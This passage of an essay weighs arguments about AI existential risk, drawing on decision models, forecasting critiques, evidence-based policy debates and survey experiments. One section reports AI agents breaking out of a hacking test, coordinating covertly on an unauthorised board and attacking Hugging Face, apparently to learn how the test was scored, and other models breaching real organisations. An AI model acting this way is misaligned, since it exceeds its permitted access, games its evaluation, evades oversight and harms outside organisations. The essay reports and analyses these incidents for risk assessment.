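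Some advocates go much further and claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, because it protects everyone who might ever live. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this claim in *High risk, low reward*, without discounting anybody for being born later. In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future after this century's danger is then

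v(1 − r)/r

or four centuries' worth if r is 20 per cent, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent. If we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone, the gain is fv, whatever r is. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. A higher risk leaves more for us to remove now, but also makes it less likely that humanity will survive the centuries that follow, and the two effects cancel.

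If later centuries are more valuable than this one, a higher estimate of risk weakens the case for reducing it. Suppose value grows as the square of the number of centuries, so that the hundredth century from now is worth 10,000 times as much as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.2 per cent a century, but 4.5 times as much if it is 20 per cent.

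People who think the risk is high can avoid this result by arguing that the danger is temporary. If a 20 per cent risk lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. But if the risk falls only to 1 per cent, the same reduction is worth 1.6 centuries, and if the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, it is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom or wealth, or settlements in space, would make humanity safe enough soon enough.

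However, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. Many of the people who worry most about AI think that the transition to it will be the decisive danger. If they are right that survivors would then be safe, reducing the risk could again have astronomical value. The model therefore shows what the advocates need to prove, but not that they are wrong. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues separately that correcting three common errors puts the value of reducing the risk far below leading estimates.

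The constant risk in Thorstad's model works like the allowance for extinction in Stern's discount rate, but is much larger. A risk of 20 per cent a century is about 0.22 per cent a year, so a benefit a thousand years away keeps about 11 per cent of its weight. The result in Thorstad's simplest model is modest but still large by the standards of ordinary research review, because reducing this century's risk by a hundredth of its current level is worth a year of life for everyone in the world.

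### Probabilities without a track record

Thorstad's formulas need a value for r, and some critics think nobody can supply one for AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, make the most detailed case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know from thousands of small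 impacts how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, the theory would have to cover technical progress and government, and no comparable theory exists.

Estimates of this risk rest on personal judgement, and people's judgements vary widely. In a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. Participants debated for months, but few changed their minds.

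Narayanan and Kapoor show why past performance can't tell us which forecasters to trust about rare events. Imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who also knows but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second could exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

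They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear for humanity's survival are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives forecasters an incentive to raise their estimates, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens.

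These are good reasons to distrust any particular figure and to lower estimates from groups in which worried people are overrepresented, but they don't show that the true figure is close to zero. Nobody can use a track record to prove that 3 per cent is an exaggeration or that one in a million is realistic. Reducing 3 per cent a thousandfold still leaves 0.003 per cent, or 240,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. That is enough to count in a decision about one project if the project contributes a substantial share of the risk.

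Narayanan and Kapoor also need some estimates of their own. They reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think these would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that if forecasts are this unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk either.

Their argument about legitimacy is stronger. When a government restricts people's freedom, it owes them a justification that doesn't rest on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a risk estimate that nobody can explain doesn't provide one. But they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, so a company deciding whether to train its next model, or a funder deciding whether to pay for a project, can't cite this argument as a reason to ignore the danger.

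Another reader pointed out that reviewers can't tell from a forecast of extinction by 2100 how much one decision would change the probability. For an asteroid, we can estimate the danger if nobody does anything and then ask how much a defence would help. For AI there is no such baseline, because companies make their products more controllable in the ordinary course of business. Reviewers of a training run need an estimate of the risk that the run adds, and forecasters in the tournament weren't asked for one.

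*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities partly because they let us see who consistently predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to forecast what models will be able to do next year, but a weaker reason to forecast extinction, since someone who is good at predicting AI progress may not be good at predicting extinction.

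### Demands for evidence first

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the evidence we have is a biased sample of the evidence that exists.

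Some evidence about AI harms never reaches the public. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court may later see the document. Some harms are also harder to study than others. Developers can easily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but it may still express biases that are harder to detect.

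A good safety record can also mislead people about the risk of disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety, since at 95 per cent confidence they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent per flight. Human extinction can happen only once, and direct evidence of it would come too late for anyone to use.

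Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco companies and others used calls for more research to delay regulation, and they argue that the AI industry has a similar interest in encouraging doubt. A prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that the article did not disclose. This is a reason to check their claims carefully, although an argument can be sound even if its author gains from it. Industry money probably makes published evidence look too reassuring, while Narayanan and Kapoor's point about selection suggests that the people who volunteer estimates of extinction risk may be too worried. There is no reason to expect the two biases to balance.

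Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing the first kind, such as a ban on deploying certain models. They think poor evidence is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner, because those rules would produce better evidence. They list 15 measures, including a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They call the burden light and note that large developers have already promised to do much of this, but they don't measure the burden, which could be heavier for smaller firms.

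Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and several of these measures would qualify. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, though they would still disagree about whether an unmeasured risk could justify stopping a project.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't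 discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

After these incidents, a reviewer can no longer call it speculative that agents would leave a test environment and work together on an unauthorised attack. The incidents are also evidence about the people in charge, who set up the tests badly and in one case took a week to recognise what had happened.

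But to cause a catastrophe, the agents would also have to stay beyond human control after people noticed, and have some means of killing on an enormous scale. Neither incident showed that they could do either. Suppose a reviewer had put the chance of a serious breakout at 1 in 10, the chance that people would then fail to stop it at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 1 in 1,000. The combined chance would be 1 in 10 million. If the reviewer now treats a breakout as practically certain, the combined chance rises tenfold but is still only 1 in a million.

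That calculation holds the probabilities of the later steps fixed, so it may understate the risk. A model capable enough to escape from better defences would probably also be harder to stop and better at causing harm, so reviewers would have to re-estimate those probabilities for each new generation of models. The Hugging Face attack is most useful as evidence about the first step, much as records of laboratory accidents are evidence about how often germs escape.

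### Losing control suddenly or gradually

Many accounts of existential risk involve a single decisive event from which nobody can recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with an accumulative path, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually classify these harms as ethical or social risks rather than threats to humanity's survival.

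A reviewer can give more weight to later correction when a harm would develop slowly and be reversible. People may then reasonably go ahead, watch the results and change course, and the chance that they will succeed lowers the expected harm. A sudden and permanent loss of control over an AI system leaves no such opportunity, so the hope of a remedy justifies a lower estimate of the expected harm only if the remedy would be ready before control was lost.

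Gradual harm is easier to correct at first, but each step may look too small to be worth stopping. For example, a country could hand ten essential services to AI systems one after another, including its electricity supply, banking and news verification. It could recover if any one of them failed, and perhaps any five. If all ten failed together, it would not have enough working systems left to repair them. A reviewer who considered each handover separately might approve all ten, because none would cause a catastrophe by itself.

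OpenAI's framework can miss this path because its criteria leave out slow harms that people can still reverse. Someone else would have to track the accumulated harm and decide when it was becoming too difficult to reverse. The accumulative view also makes it harder to separate present harms from catastrophic ones, since a biased or unreliable system in use today may contribute to a later disaster. It remains to be shown that such harms would combine into a catastrophe before society corrected them.

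### Many developers, each adding a little

Suppose 20 companies each carry out one training run a year, and each run has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction. The chance of extinction is about 2 per cent in the first year and 18 per cent over ten years, even though each company could truthfully say that its own run was 99.9 per cent safe.

In this case the diffuseness argument fails even for a single company. Its run has an expected harm of 8 million deaths, which remains large whatever the other 19 companies decide. If they all go ahead, the twentieth company still adds almost 0.1 percentage points to the year's total risk.

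A developer, like the two laboratories with the same dangerous method, may say that a rival would do the same anyway. How good an excuse this is depends on where the danger comes from. If each model might escape because of flaws in its own training, every new model adds to the danger, and a rival's decision to proceed is no excuse. If the danger comes from a discovery that anybody could use once it existed, the second developer to make it adds little danger. One developer's restraint might then only delay the discovery, although the delay could give others time to prepare. A developer that uses this excuse should therefore say which situation it is in.

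The risk is also spread across many people. For any one person, a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies is as dangerous as the certain death of one person in every 1,000, chosen at random. Many people still feel that the first is worse because nobody would be left. That judgement supports giving extinction extra weight, so the wide spread of the risk is no reason to discount it.

### The benefits are speculative too

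The case for building advanced AI also relies on uncertain and distant effects, such as curing diseases and making people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much existential risk would be worth accepting for these benefits.

In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a yearly chance of killing everyone. As people become richer, extra consumption does them less good and they have more to lose by dying. Society should therefore keep using the AI only until

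v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. (In the Ramsey rule, δ stood for something else.) An American year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v starts at about 6. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, g/δ is 10, and using the AI is worthwhile for a while.

How long society should continue depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value and plays the same part as η in the Ramsey rule. If γ is 1, society should continue for 40 years. People become 55 times as rich, but there is a one in three chance that everyone dies first. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 per cent higher and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead, g/δ is only 5 and society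 shouldn't start. Jones says he made up the two risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

In his second model, society faces the whole danger at once when it adopts AI. He calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, which doesn't require an estimate of the actual risk. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

| What AI provides | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
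|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much anyone can benefit from consumption. Longer lives justify far more risk, because they are the same kind of good that extinction would destroy.

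Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on what benefits AI brings. If γ is 2 and AI brings only unlimited consumption, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy more of what matters. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer. Someone who objects to discounting later generations could therefore accept an enormous risk to people alive now.

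That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed alternative to adopting AI. In the model, a society that declines AI never lowers its death rate in any other way, and it can't wait for safer AI. An online post that extends Jones's work, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, also considers pausing AI, and its corrected calculations make a pause the best choice for some values of the model's parameters. Jones also notes that it may be best to delay until further work can no longer make AI safer.

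His figures give a rough idea of when a delay would be worthwhile. AI that halved the death rate would prevent about 40 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. If we count each death equally and leave out later generations, delaying AI for a year is worthwhile if that year's safety work lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. A smaller reduction would be enough if we counted years of life lost, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old and the average victim of extinction would lose more years.

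A reviewer also has to apply the same standard of evidence to the benefits as to the risks. The US economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, so 10 per cent growth there has no close precedent, and a sudden doubling of life expectancy has even less. Anyone who dismisses the extinction estimates because nothing similar has happened before should dismiss these benefits for the same reason. There is better evidence for more modest benefits, since AI already helps researchers study proteins and search for drugs, but modest benefits justify less risk.

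The people who would gain most may also want to take more risk than the people who decide. In the first model, with γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2 per cent, someone with average American consumption should stop immediately, while someone with half as much should continue until their consumption has risen by about 70 per cent. A committee of well-paid professionals would therefore tend to refuse gambles that poorer people might accept, and poor people in most countries have no vote on either decision.

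### Present harms and attention

Critics of the focus on extinction often say it distracts people from what AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing discrimination. *Big bang, low bar* responds to one well-known example, a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential risk headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group rated immediate harms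 as more likely than existential ones.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect was borderline significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

The experiments measured what people said just after reading a few headlines, but money and time are limited in a way that concern is not. A funder that pays for research on loss of control can't spend the same grant on biased medical algorithms, and a committee has only so many hours. Those conflicts are real, but studying them requires evidence about budgets and agendas. They also don't change the size of either harm. If a board has time for only one investigation, it should choose the one likely to prevent more harm, which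 may well be the one into present harm if a study will cause thousands of patients to be misjudged next year.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about weights

Jones's cut-offs can be combined with the tournament forecasts to show whether two reviewers disagree about the world or about what matters. Take the case in which AI brings 10 per cent growth but no improvement in health:

| Estimated chance of extinction | γ = 2 (accept up to 4.9%) | γ = 3 (accept up to 1.9%) |
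|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, median superforecaster | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 3%, median AI expert | Go ahead | Stop |
| 12%, upper-quartile AI expert | Stop | Stop |

Two reviewers in the same row agree about the danger but disagree about how much extra wealth is worth, so more research on AI might never settle their disagreement. Two reviewers in the same column disagree about how great the danger is, which is a question of fact, so a convincing safety case or another serious incident could change one of their minds.

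Most of the disputes about AI are at least partly factual in this sense, including when dangerous abilities will arrive, whether people could regain control, whether a rival would build the same system, and whether humanity would be safe afterwards. How much weight to give people not yet born is a dispute about values, and so is whether everyone dying together is worse than the same number of separate deaths. The dispute over the value of γ is partly factual and partly about values. Economists can study how much money people demand before they take a risk, but how far to let richer people's caution decide for poorer people is a moral question.

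The verdicts in the table are also too favourable to going ahead, because the model includes only two options, using AI and never using it. Suppose a year's delay would lower the chance of extinction from 3 to 2 per cent. If AI would bring no health gains, the delay would forgo one year of faster growth but save an expected 80 million lives. The two reviewers in the middle row could then agree to wait, though they would still disagree about what to do if waiting were impossible.
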